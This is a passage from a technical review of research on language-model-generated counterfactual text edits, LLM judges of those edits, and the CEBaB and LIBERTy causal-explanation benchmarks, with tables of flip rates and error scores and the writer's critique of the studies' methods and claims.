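|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 51 | 0.16 | 81% | | | | |
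| Human crowd | 48 | 0.14 | 86% | 0.19 | 80% | 0.31 | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.19 | 42% | 0.16 | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 49 | 0.29 | 94% | 0.21 | 66% | 0.49 | 77% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 47 | 0.64 | 78% | 0.28 | 39% | | |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 34 | 1.37 | 93% | 0.23 | 47% | | |
| Mistral (7B) | 49 | 1.06 | 95% | 0.46 | 44% | 0.69 | 67% |
| Mistral (56B) | 36 | 0.57 | 95% | 0.21 | 32% | 0.56 | 70% |

(Llama 2's safety mechanism stopped it from writing hate speech edits.)

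Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models write fluently but struggle to keep their changes small. On film reviews, GPT-4 changed twice as much as the crowdworkers did, and the number of changes made by the larger Llama 2 exceeded the length of the original review. GPT-3.5 changed as little as people did, but it flipped fewer labels than they did on every task.

GPT-4 had a higher flip rate than human editors on film reviews, but this doesn't show that it edits them better. The flip rate depends on a pretrained classifier, and a review rewritten entirely in glowing terms is easier to classify than one in which a few complaints have become compliments. The classifier's mistakes can also lower the flip rate. When crowdworkers changed the first sentence of an SNLI pair, the flip rate was only 59%, and it seems unlikely that they failed at two in five of these edits.

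Nguyen and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original texts plus each writer's edits. For film reviews, machine edits were nearly as useful as human ones. Accuracy on crowd-edited reviews was 91.7% after training without edits, 95.9% with human edits and between 93.4% and 95.3% with machine edits. For SNLI, human edits raised accuracy on the original test pairs from 71.9% to 76.7%, while every set of machine edits lowered it, to between 48.7% and 63.5%. A likely reason is that many machine edits didn't achieve their intended label, so the classifier learned from mislabeled examples.

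Some of the SNLI failures are shortcuts. When asked to make one sentence follow from another, models sometimes copy the other sentence, though GPT-3.5, which did this most often, did so in only 4.27% of cases. Other failures are strange, such as when Llama 2 changed two men in costumes with fake carrot noses, top hats and fur coats into two women with real carrot noses, no hats and no coats.

These models may also have seen the reference texts during training. One of GPT-4's edits was identical to a crowdworker's.

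### Language models as judges

If people have to check every machine edit, much of the saving disappears, so it matters whether a language model can do the checking. Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 human edits together with a label and asked, on a scale from 1 to 4, whether the edit fitted that label. For half of the test, they supplied a wrong label on purpose. The table shows how often each judge agreed:

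| Texts | GPT-3.5, right label | GPT-3.5, wrong label | GPT-4, right label | GPT-4, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96% | 23% | 92% | 1% |
| Inference, first sentence | 99% | 94% | 88% | 41% |
| Inference, second sentence | 99% | 96% | 96% | 42% |

GPT-3.5 accepted almost any label for the sentence pairs. Both models did better when they had to choose among the three labels, and GPT-4 chose correctly for 59% of the edits to the first sentence and 76% of those to the second. For a benchmark like CEBaB, this is a reason to have a judge pick a review's sentiment about the food from a list, instead of asking whether the review is now negative about the food.

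GPT-4 also gave its own edits the highest average score on the SNLI and hate speech tasks. On film reviews it scored two other models marginally higher, but it scored both groups of human writers below itself. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 14 film reviews where GPT-4 had scored an expert's edit below its own on every criterion, and disagreed with it on 12. They had picked these cases because they looked suspicious, so 12 in 14 is not an estimate of how often GPT-4 is wrong. They noticed that GPT-4 had made unnecessary changes, including to mentions of torture and sex, and they suspect that its safety training makes it prefer the cleaned-up text. Such edits would be a problem in a concept benchmark because they would add a second change that none of the concept labels records.

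Newer judge models still have this problem. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 judge models with 90 people on edits by five Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. The best judges came from a different model family than the model that wrote the edits and had no extra training on the dataset, but even the best judge's flip rate differed from the human one by 22.78% on average. Judges both overestimated and underestimated the flip rate. When Llama 3 (70B) edited sentences from film reviews, people found that 42% of the edits had changed the sentiment, while the same model, used as a judge, gave a figure of 86%. On SNLI, people accepted every edit they read, while the judges rejected between 14% and 62%. (These figures take the printed differences as the human rate minus the judge's. The paper describes them the other way round, which would give flip rates above 100%.) The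 human rates are rough, because people read only 45 edits for each writer and dataset and agreed with each other only moderately, but this is not enough to explain a gap of 44 points.

In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), 48 people rated how coherent and trustworthy they found models' explanations of their own answers. Some explanations were in plain words and others were edited inputs. The participants' ratings correlated weakly or negatively with those of model judges.

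### Models that edit to explain themselves

A language model can also write counterfactuals to explain its own answers. It answers a question, then rewrites the input so that its answer would change. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tests how well models do this. The model has to answer the rewritten input in a fresh conversation, because seeing its first answer may bias the second.

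Kalyvas and colleagues tested how often ten models' edits to a text changed the models' own answers. On film reviews, 3%, 80% and 82% of edits succeeded for Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 rose from 17% at 1.5 billion parameters to 94% at 72 billion. Averaged over all their settings, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. Their results on natural language inference show the same trend, but I would put more weight on the film reviews because the prompt they print for the inference task has an example backwards. It treats "An animal is running outside" as implying that a dog is chasing a ball.

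Model size may matter less above the smallest sizes when there are more than two possible answers. In the 2026 study with the 48 raters, Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters flipped 65%, 67% and 64% of their own SNLI answers and 35%, 38% and 31% of their news answers. The models in that study listed the important words before editing. In Kalyvas and colleagues' experiment, a similar step made the edits smaller and closer to the passages that people had marked, but often less likely to flip the model's answer. In those cases, the explanation looks more human but describes the model less well. For Qwen 2.5 (32B) on film reviews, the step lowered the flip rate from 92% to 82% and raised the share of changes inside the marked passages from 43% to 60%.

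A model can also achieve a high flip rate by making very large edits, and in free text nobody knows the smallest edit that would have worked. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by describing people and houses with two to four features each. For houses, these were floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and the model had to say whether the price exceeded $1.5 million. They ran each model on every possible combination of feature values, 1,600 for houses, so they could look up the nearest house that would have changed the answer.

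When simply asked for a counterfactual, OpenAI's o3 always wrote one that changed its own answer. But its edits overshot the nearest successful one by 16% of the largest possible distance for predictions of income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. To make a house expensive, o3 chose the biggest one available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. When the prompt asked for the smallest possible change, successful edits overshot by 1% or 2%, but only about 40% of edits changed o3's answer. The other six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, faced the same trade-off, and none found the exact smallest edit in more than 32% of cases on any dataset. Unstable answers don't explain the failures, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3's failed edits failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question.

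Kalyvas and colleagues, by contrast, describe their models' edits as close to the original. Both findings can be true because an edit can keep three quarters of a review and still change far more than necessary. The strongest models in all these studies date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Flipping a label versus changing a concept

Label flips are hard to use for measuring concepts because a counterfactual can change other features too. For example, using the biggest house as the counterfactual changes the answer, but it also changes every feature at once, so we can't tell how much the bedrooms mattered.

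The same thing can happen in a text without showing up in the usual scores. Suppose we want to make "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" a bad review with as few changes as possible. A model might write "Terrible lobster and decor, and rude waiter", which replaces two of the seven words, for a distance of 0.29. The earlier edit for bad food, "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", has the same distance because it also replaces two words. Both edits are fluent and lower the rating, but the first also condemns the decor.

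Invented outputs show what that does to an estimate:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output on the original | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Change when only the food is bad | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.05 | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Change when food and decor are bad | +0.55 | +0.18 | −0.12 | −0.42 | −0.19 |

Using the label-flipping edit in place of the food edit would give an L2 error of 0.41, compared with 0.55 for claiming that food has no effect. Most of the error comes from the one-star column, where the decor's contribution looks like the food's.

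Flipping the prediction is an even worse way to measure concepts with small effects. A writer who has to flip it by changing only what the text says about noise will usually either fail or add other complaints. A method like iFlip, which keeps revising until the prediction changes, makes such additions more likely. The prompt in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' pipeline even allows the model to change the text's meaning. That is reasonable for finding any route to another answer, but not for measuring one concept.

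Small edit distances can also be misleading. A benchmark that kept only the smallest edits would exclude many of CEBaB's near-complete rewrites, some of which were probably necessary.

A concept edit needs a label for every concept before and after the change, and studies of label flips don't collect those. At CEBaB's rates, five judgements on each of four concepts cost $0.70 per text. With these checks, a human edit costs $0.95 and a machine edit at GPT-3's price costs about $0.71, so machine editing saves about a quarter of the money if people still do the checking. Larger savings would require a model to judge the edits too, and the evidence so far suggests it would accept some edits that people reject and reject others that people accept.

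## Do the rankings hold when a causal model produces the counterfactuals?

In CEBaB, a person decides what a review would have said if the food had been bad. In LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues leave that decision to a set of equations and a language model, so they know the whole process behind every text. Methods that had a language model edit the text did better on CEBaB than methods that looked for a similar existing text, but this order reverses on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the fact that methods can score well on CEBaB by imitating human editors, but their results only partly fit this explanation.

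### Texts written from equations

A structural causal model is a set of equations, each of which computes one variable from its causes and a noise term that stands for everything the other variables leave out. In LIBERTy, the variables are concepts such as a nurse's age and department. For each new text, a program draws the noise at random and computes the concepts in order from causes to effects. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then receives the concepts' values, but not the causal graph, and writes a text that expresses them.

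A structural counterfactual changes one variable, keeps all the noise fixed and recomputes everything that depends on the change. The noise behind a real text is hard to recover, but LIBERTy already has it because the program recorded each noise value when drawing it.

The writing step has to be repeatable too. A language model normally picks each word at random, weighted by probability. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most probable word, so the same instructions should give the same text. Toker and colleagues report that with random picking, changing a single concept value in the instructions often produced an entirely new story.

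At zero temperature, each combination of concept values yields only one text, and the texts sound alike. To fix this, Toker and colleagues add two more noise variables, a persona and a template. The persona is a few invented facts about the writer, such as a hobby or a family anecdote. The template is an outline, taken from a real text in two of the three datasets. Both stay the same in the counterfactual, so it tells roughly the same story as the original.

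Fixing all the noise makes the reference effect exact for this process, whereas a human edit in CEBaB is one of many possible wordings. Toker and colleagues still call their counterfactuals "silver" rather than gold because the texts are synthetic.

### Nurses, patients and job applicants

LIBERTy has three datasets:

| | Workplace violence | Disease detection | CV screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Interview between a nurse and the personnel department | Post on a medical forum | Personal statement |
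| Outcome to predict | No, verbal or physical violence | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended |
| Concepts | Gender, age, race, tenure, licence, department, seniority | Seven symptoms | Gender, race, age, education, socioeconomic status, experience, volunteering, certificates |
| Average length | 351 words | 311 words | 313 words |
| Test pairs | 1,317 | 932 | 998 |

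The causal graph for the nurse interviews comes from a 2004 study of violence against nurses in Minnesota, and the other two graphs are based on medical literature and American labour statistics. In the interviews and the CVs, the concepts cause the outcome. In the forum posts, the disease causes the symptoms, so changing a patient's fever does not change the disease.

For each test text, Toker and colleagues chose three concept changes at random and generated a counterfactual for each. The explanation methods learned from 500 separate texts, none of them counterfactuals, whereas on CEBaB some methods had learned from counterfactuals.

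Thirteen graduates rated a sample of the texts 4.79 for coherence and 4.85 for fluency, on scales from 1 to 5. They also checked whether the texts stated or implied the concept values, and found 100% of the values in the forum posts, 97.9% in the interviews and 84.7% in the CVs. Toker and colleagues suspect that the figure for CVs is lower because GPT-4o filters socially sensitive content more heavily. If a value is missing from the text both before and after a change, the reference effect measures only accidental differences in wording.

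The raters also judged how likely it was that the same person had written both texts of a pair, in parallel worlds where one concept differed. The average was 4.44, with the CVs lowest at 4.07. This shows that the pairs are believable, but they could still differ in unintended ways.

### When a nurse's gender changes

The equations for the nurses represent every category as a number. Gender is 0 for women and 1 for men. Race runs from 0 to 3, in an order that has no meaning outside the equations.

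tenure = 0.8 × age + noise

licence = 0.3 × gender + 0.3 × race + 0.2 × age + noise

department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise

seniority = 0.4 × age + 0.1 × (gender + race) + 0.3 × (tenure + licence) + noise

violence = 0.5 × (gender + department) − 0.2 × (age + race + licence + tenure + seniority) + 0.8 + noise

The program rounds each result to a whole number and keeps it within the allowed range. Take a Hispanic nurse (race 1) in the middle age group (age 1). Her noise terms are 0.05 for tenure, −0.1 for licence, 0.3 for department, 0 for seniority and 0.3 for violence. The table shows each result before and after rounding:

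| | Woman | Man, with all consequences | Man, everything else kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure | 0.85 → 1 | 0.85 → 1 | 1 |
| Licence | 0.4 → 0 (practical nurse) | 0.7 → 1 (registered nurse) | 0 |
| Department | 1.1 → 1 (intensive care) | 1.6 → 2 (psychiatry) | 1 |
| Seniority | 0.8 → 1 | 1.2 → 1 | 1 |
| Violence | 0.8 → 1 (verbal) | 1.6 → 2 (physical) | 1.3 → 1 (verbal) |

The middle column is LIBERTy's counterfactual, which shows the total effect of gender, including the effects of everything else that gender changes. The last column shows the direct effect, with licence, department and seniority held fixed. Before rounding, the total effect on the violence score is +0.8. The direct effect is +0.5, the move to psychiatry adds another 0.5, and the higher licence subtracts 0.2.

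An editor who must change the gender and keep all else constant would write the interview in the last column, so the comparison would measure the direct effect of gender. A classifier that had learned these equations perfectly would not change its answer on the editor's text, but would change it from verbal to physical violence on LIBERTy's text.

CEBaB's edit pairs resemble the last column, because two texts form a pair only if their other labels match. In the graph that Abraham and colleagues assume, no concept influences another, so the total and direct effects are the same. The two effects would differ if service influenced food, for example if a slow waiter let the soup go cold.

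The right effect to measure depends on the question. The direct effect measures whether a model treats a man and a woman with identical careers differently, while the total effect, which LIBERTy uses throughout, measures how its decisions differ between men and women overall. The two can be far apart, as in the CV equations, where gender directly influences only education, and the applicant's quality depends on education, experience, volunteering and certificates. The direct effect of gender on quality is therefore zero, and the total effect comes entirely from men receiving higher degrees in this invented world.

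### Five ways to match and one way to erase

Toker and colleagues explain five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen 2.5 model on LIBERTy's texts, and they prompted Llama 3.1 (8B) and GPT-4o without training them.

Five of the eight explanation methods use matching. Each searches its 500 texts for those with the wanted value of the changed concept and uses the three most similar ones. They differ in what counts as similar:

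| Method | Similar texts are those with |
|---|---|
| Approx | The same predicted value for every other concept, or one mismatch if no text fits |
| ConVecs | The closest predicted probabilities for all the concepts |
| General embedding | The closest representation in a ready-made network for comparing sentences |
| Pretrained DeBERTa | The closest representation in DeBERTa before any training on the task |
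| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | The closest representation in DeBERTa after training to predict the outcome |

Gemini 1.5 Pro generates the counterfactuals by editing the benchmark's texts, which GPT-4o wrote. The prompt lists the confounders, which Gemini must leave unchanged, and the mediators, which it may adjust.

The erasure method is LEACE, the alternative to INLP mentioned earlier. Like INLP, it keeps linear classifiers from detecting the concept, but it takes one calculation instead of several rounds. It relies on the fact that a linear classifier can't do better than guessing if the texts with and without the concept have the same average representation. Suppose each representation has two uncorrelated numbers. Posts that mention fever average (3, 1), posts that don't average (1, 1), and the overall average is (2, 1). LEACE then sets the first number to 2 in every post, so a post at (4, 2)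 moves to (2, 2), and both groups average (2, 1). When the numbers are correlated, LEACE uses the correlations to find the smallest change that makes the averages equal.

The estimated effect is the difference between the model's outputs with and without the erasure. Toker and colleagues apply LEACE only to the forum posts, where a missing concept can naturally mean "no fever", whereas there is no category for a nurse without a gender. Their description of the implementation is also a little worrying, because they computed the erasure from the model's final layer but say they applied it at the embedding layer, which normally comes first. If they did, the erasure may have removed something other than the symptom.

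### The new ranking

The error is the mean of the L2, cosine and norm distances, and order-faithfulness is the share of pairs of concept changes that a method orders correctly. The last column shows each method's score for ranking whole concepts by importance, averaged over the models and datasets it covers.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness | Ranking of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
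| ConVecs | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| General embedding | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Pretrained DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ConceptSHAP | | | 0.41 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5 on both kinds of ordering. Generated counterfactuals and LEACE do no better than that on individual texts, and ConceptSHAP does worse than chance at ranking whole concepts.

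The row for LEACE covers only the forum posts and the three trained models, so it isn't comparable with the others. On those posts and models, LEACE's error is 0.65, compared with 0.59 for generated counterfactuals and 0.29 for fine-tuned matching. LEACE is still last, but only slightly behind the generated counterfactuals, and for T5 it does better than they do (0.46 against 0.54). Like INLP, it can only represent a symptom disappearing, but many of the changes make one appear or get worse.

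Methods with good average scores also make some consequential mistakes. Experience, education and race have the three largest true effects on GPT-4o's judgement of the CVs. Fine-tuned matching ranks age third and generated counterfactuals rank socioeconomic status third, so an auditor relying on either list would not learn that race was among the three strongest influences.

### A matching method close to one of the models

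The best method finds its matches with a DeBERTa that has learned to predict the outcome, and one of the explained models is also a DeBERTa trained to predict the outcome. The errors for each explained model, averaged over the datasets, show how much this matters:

| Method | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
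| ConVecs | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| General embedding | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The error is three times as high for GPT-4o as for DeBERTa. Without DeBERTa, the average error is 0.39 for fine-tuned matching and 0.46 for ConVecs, so fine-tuned matching still leads, but by less. For Llama, the fine-tuned network is barely better than an off-the-shelf one.

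It is fair to use a network that resembles the explained model, since people who explain their own classifier can do the same. But the main figure of 0.34 covers a mix of cases, and the relevant figure for someone explaining a commercial language model is closer to 0.48.

The success of this method is also surprising. On CEBaB, matching with an embedding trained to predict the star rating was no better than choosing a candidate at random, probably because it tends to select reviews with the same rating, which makes every effect look small. The same should happen with the nurses. To estimate what would change if the nurse in the example were a man, this kind of matching should tend to select a man whose predicted outcome is verbal violence, like hers. He might be a practical nurse in intensive care, and the estimated effect of gender would be zero, although the predicted outcome changes to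 physical violence in the true counterfactual.

Toker and colleagues write that their results for matching agree with those on CEBaB, and suggest that training on the task produces more meaningful neighbours. This suggestion doesn't explain why the same method was among the worst on CEBaB and the best on LIBERTy. Perhaps the trained network keeps enough detail about the individual concepts in LIBERTy's texts, where a few concepts determine everything. It would be unwise to recommend this method for texts outside LIBERTy until somebody has reproduced the result and found the reason for it.

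### Does CEBaB reward imitation?

Toker and colleagues argue that people and language models both edit a text as little as possible when they have to change one concept. A benchmark with human-written references would then measure how well a method mimics human editing rather than causal effects. Generated counterfactuals would fail on LIBERTy because they follow a writer's assumptions rather than the mechanism that produced the text.

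Some of this is convincing. An editor and a language model would both leave out a consequence like the nurse's move to psychiatry, and a benchmark with only human references can't reveal the omission.

But the claim that CEBaB doesn't assess causal effects goes too far. If a classifier's output changes when somebody edits a review, the edit caused the change. Toker and colleagues say that an explanation only has to be faithful to the model it explains, and that it doesn't matter whether their equations describe the real world. By that standard, a human edit is as legitimate an intervention as a change generated by their equations. So the dispute is about which intervention's effect people want to know.

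Their results also suggest that neglecting the downstream effects of a change is not the main reason for the reversal. Approx searches for a text in which every other concept keeps its old value. For the nurse, it would search for a text about a male practical nurse in intensive care, so it targets the direct effect, as a cautious editor would. Its error is still lower, at 0.45 compared with 0.55 for Gemini, which was allowed to change the mediators.

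The forum posts are stronger evidence against the explanation. Five of the seven symptoms influence nothing else in the equations, so their total and direct effects are identical and a minimal edit is the right counterfactual. The other two, light sensitivity and nasal congestion, influence only headache. If ignoring the mechanism were the problem, generated counterfactuals should do best on these posts, but they do worst, with an error of 0.67 compared with 0.47 for the interviews and 0.52 for the CVs.

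Something else must have gone wrong with the forum posts, and Toker and colleagues don't discuss what. The generated texts have an order-faithfulness of 0.36 there, and only 0.10 for Llama, while random guessing would get about 0.5. One possible cause is that many of Gemini's edits left Llama's output unchanged, since a difference of zero has no sign to match the reference. The posts also seem to describe symptoms in stock phrases. In one printed pair, both texts call the mild headache a gentle but persistent discomfort. A classifier trained on such posts may depend on GPT-4o's phrases and respond less to Gemini's. The training can't be the whole explanation, because the errors are even larger for Llama and GPT-4o, which weren't trained on the posts.

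The comparison between prompts should have shown whether attention to consequences helps, but the preprint of January 2026 is unclear about it. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the CVs and the three trained models:

| Prompt | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Only Change | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fix All | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Fix Confounders | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mediators and Confounders | 0.57 | 0.54 |

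They call Mediators and Confounders the best prompt and use it in all the other experiments, but Fix All is better on both measures in their own results. The choice doesn't affect the ranking much. Even with an error of 0.54, generated counterfactuals would still rank behind all five matching methods for these models and texts, since the worst of those methods have errors of about 0.52.

According to the description, Fix All tells Gemini to keep every other concept fixed, but the printed prompt lists the concepts and says that some may need adjusting for consistency. Only Change, which has the worst scores, is the prompt that tells Gemini to keep everything else unchanged. If Toker and colleagues used the printed prompts, allowing for consequences helped, as their theory predicts. If the descriptions are right, the strictest prompt scored best, which contradicts the theory. The gap between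 the prompts is at most 0.05, so neither reading can explain the distance to the best matching methods.

Even with a good prompt, Gemini has to guess how far each mediator should move. It can't infer from general knowledge that male nurses in this dataset tend to work in psychiatry, because Toker and colleagues set that tendency in an equation. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests such steps separately, including whether a language model can find the mediators and infer their new values. A similar test on LIBERTy's graphs would show whether Gemini's mediators were wrong.

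A simpler explanation for the reversal is that LIBERTy's outcomes depend only on the labelled concepts and noise. A trained classifier therefore has little else to learn from the texts, and a match with the right concept values is nearly as good as a counterfactual. Restaurant reviews contain unlabelled details that matter, such as the price, and an edit preserves them while a match doesn't. GPT-4o's results on the CVs also fit this explanation. It had no training on LIBERTy and may respond to anything in a personal statement, and the generated counterfactuals have the lowest error of all the methods in that test, 0.43 compared with 0.50 for fine-tuned matching.

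Toker and colleagues claim that generated counterfactuals mimic human edits and miss the structural effect. Asking people to edit a few hundred of LIBERTy's texts would test this directly. The claim would be right if the human edits had errors as large as Gemini's and Gemini's edits were close to the human ones. If the human edits had much smaller errors, the problem would be Gemini's editing.

### Synthetic texts from a single writer

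GPT-4o wrote the test texts, their counterfactuals and the 500 texts that the matching methods search. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Medium Is Not the Message* that embedding similarity scores depend on a text's source as well as its content. In LIBERTy every match has the same source as the reference, so this effect is absent and matching looks easier than it would be in a mixed collection of real CVs. Gemini's edits, by contrast, put a second writer's sentences into GPT-4o's text.

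Toker and colleagues similarly attribute the success of matching to the candidates coming from the same process as the references. This seems right, but it is also a limitation. A pool of real CVs would come from the right process too, but it would have hundreds of writers and many unlabelled differences among them.

The LIBERTy paper answers the general complaint about synthetic text by arguing that language models write a growing share of real documents, so models will increasingly read this kind of text. That is plausible for personal statements, but it is less plausible that real applicants will write as LIBERTy's do. In the printed examples, a nurse answers "Sure, I'm male", and an applicant mentions her "medium socioeconomic background". Concepts stated this explicitly are easy to detect, which helps Approx and ConVecs in particular. A classifier trained on 500 texts got 96% of the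 concept values right for the nurses, 94% for the CVs and 90% for the forum posts.

Setting the temperature to zero also doesn't keep the rest of the text the same. In the printed nurse example, the counterfactual changes the gender and department, as the equations require, but it also drops the nurse's name, James, reorders two of the questions, and gives a new story of how the nurse got a licence. In the printed CV example, the socioeconomic status rises from low to medium, but the new version also adds that the applicant led teams and increased client engagement. If a model prefers the new CV, it may be because of the leadership rather than the background.

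Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, describe every counterfactual edit as a compound treatment, which mixes a change in the concept with incidental changes in wording. They propose comparing its effect with that of a paraphrase that changes about as much of the text but keeps the meaning. When they applied this test to MedPerturb, an existing set of altered medical texts, only 5 of 120 effects were significantly larger than the paraphrase baseline. The test can detect effects, since it found a gender bias in a dataset of short biographies.

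LIBERTy has no paraphrase baseline. Toker and colleagues could reasonably answer that the extra changes belong to the process, because GPT-4o treats leading teams as part of a medium background. The reference effect then exactly measures the effect of changing one line in GPT-4o's instructions, but it measures less exactly how much the concept itself affects the model. Such a baseline would show how large the difference is.

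### Is GPT-4o insensitive to race, gender and age?

The same counterfactuals can measure how strongly a model responds to each concept, without any explanation method. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities and average them over the texts, which gives a score between 0 and 2. For the two datasets where the concepts cause the outcome, they also compute the true effect from the equations.

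| Dataset and concept | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | DeBERTa | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses: race | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Nurses: gender | 0.59 | 0.23 | 1.19 | 1.27 |
| Nurses: age | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| CVs: race | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| CVs: gender | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| CVs: age | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that models such as GPT-4o respond little to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them not to. In the abstract of their July 2026 version, they make this claim about proprietary language models in general, though GPT-4o is the only proprietary model they tested.

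The figures for the nurses give this little support. GPT-4o responds more to race than any other model does, and more than the equations warrant. Its scores for the three demographic concepts average 0.54, the same as its average for tenure, licence, department and seniority. If it had learned to disregard demographics, the two averages would differ.

The CVs don't show how GPT-4o responds directly to an applicant's race or gender either. In that dataset, both affect the applicant's quality only through education, and the counterfactual CV changes the degree whenever the equations require it. GPT-4o's response to education is 0.68, half the true effect of 1.36. If it ignored race and gender and reacted only to the changed degrees, its scores for them should be about half the true effects, or 0.32 and 0.18. The actual scores are 0.42 and 0.21. The low scores can therefore be explained without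 training against bias, and they give no evidence that GPT-4o is unbiased. Separate counterfactuals that change the gender and keep the degree would measure the direct effect, which an auditor looking for discrimination would want.

Adding up absolute values also gives every model a score above zero, because incidental rewording always shifts the probabilities a little and the shifts can't cancel. Llama's scores for the nurses lie between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, including department, whose true effect is 1.23. Scores this uniform look more like a response to rewording than like seven equally weak effects of the concepts themselves.

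The comparison with the true effects is more meaningful for the trained models, since they could learn the equations. Toker and colleagues find that Qwen 2.5 reflects the causal structure best. This holds for the nurses, where Qwen's scores differ from the true effects by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.23 for DeBERTa's. On the CVs, DeBERTa is closer, at 0.18 against 0.22, and Qwen predicts the right outcome for only 49% of the texts.

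*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026), which builds on this line of work, constructs a graph of the language model's behaviour, because a graph of the data doesn't show how a model that never saw the data organises the same concepts. The variables are the concepts as the model perceives them, and the arrows describe how the model gets from a text to a prediction. To construct the graph, the method generates chains of counterfactuals and rejects unfaithful ones. If such a graph had an arrow from gender to the applicant's rating that bypassed education, it would indicate the direct influence that LIBERTy's sensitivity scores can't isolate.
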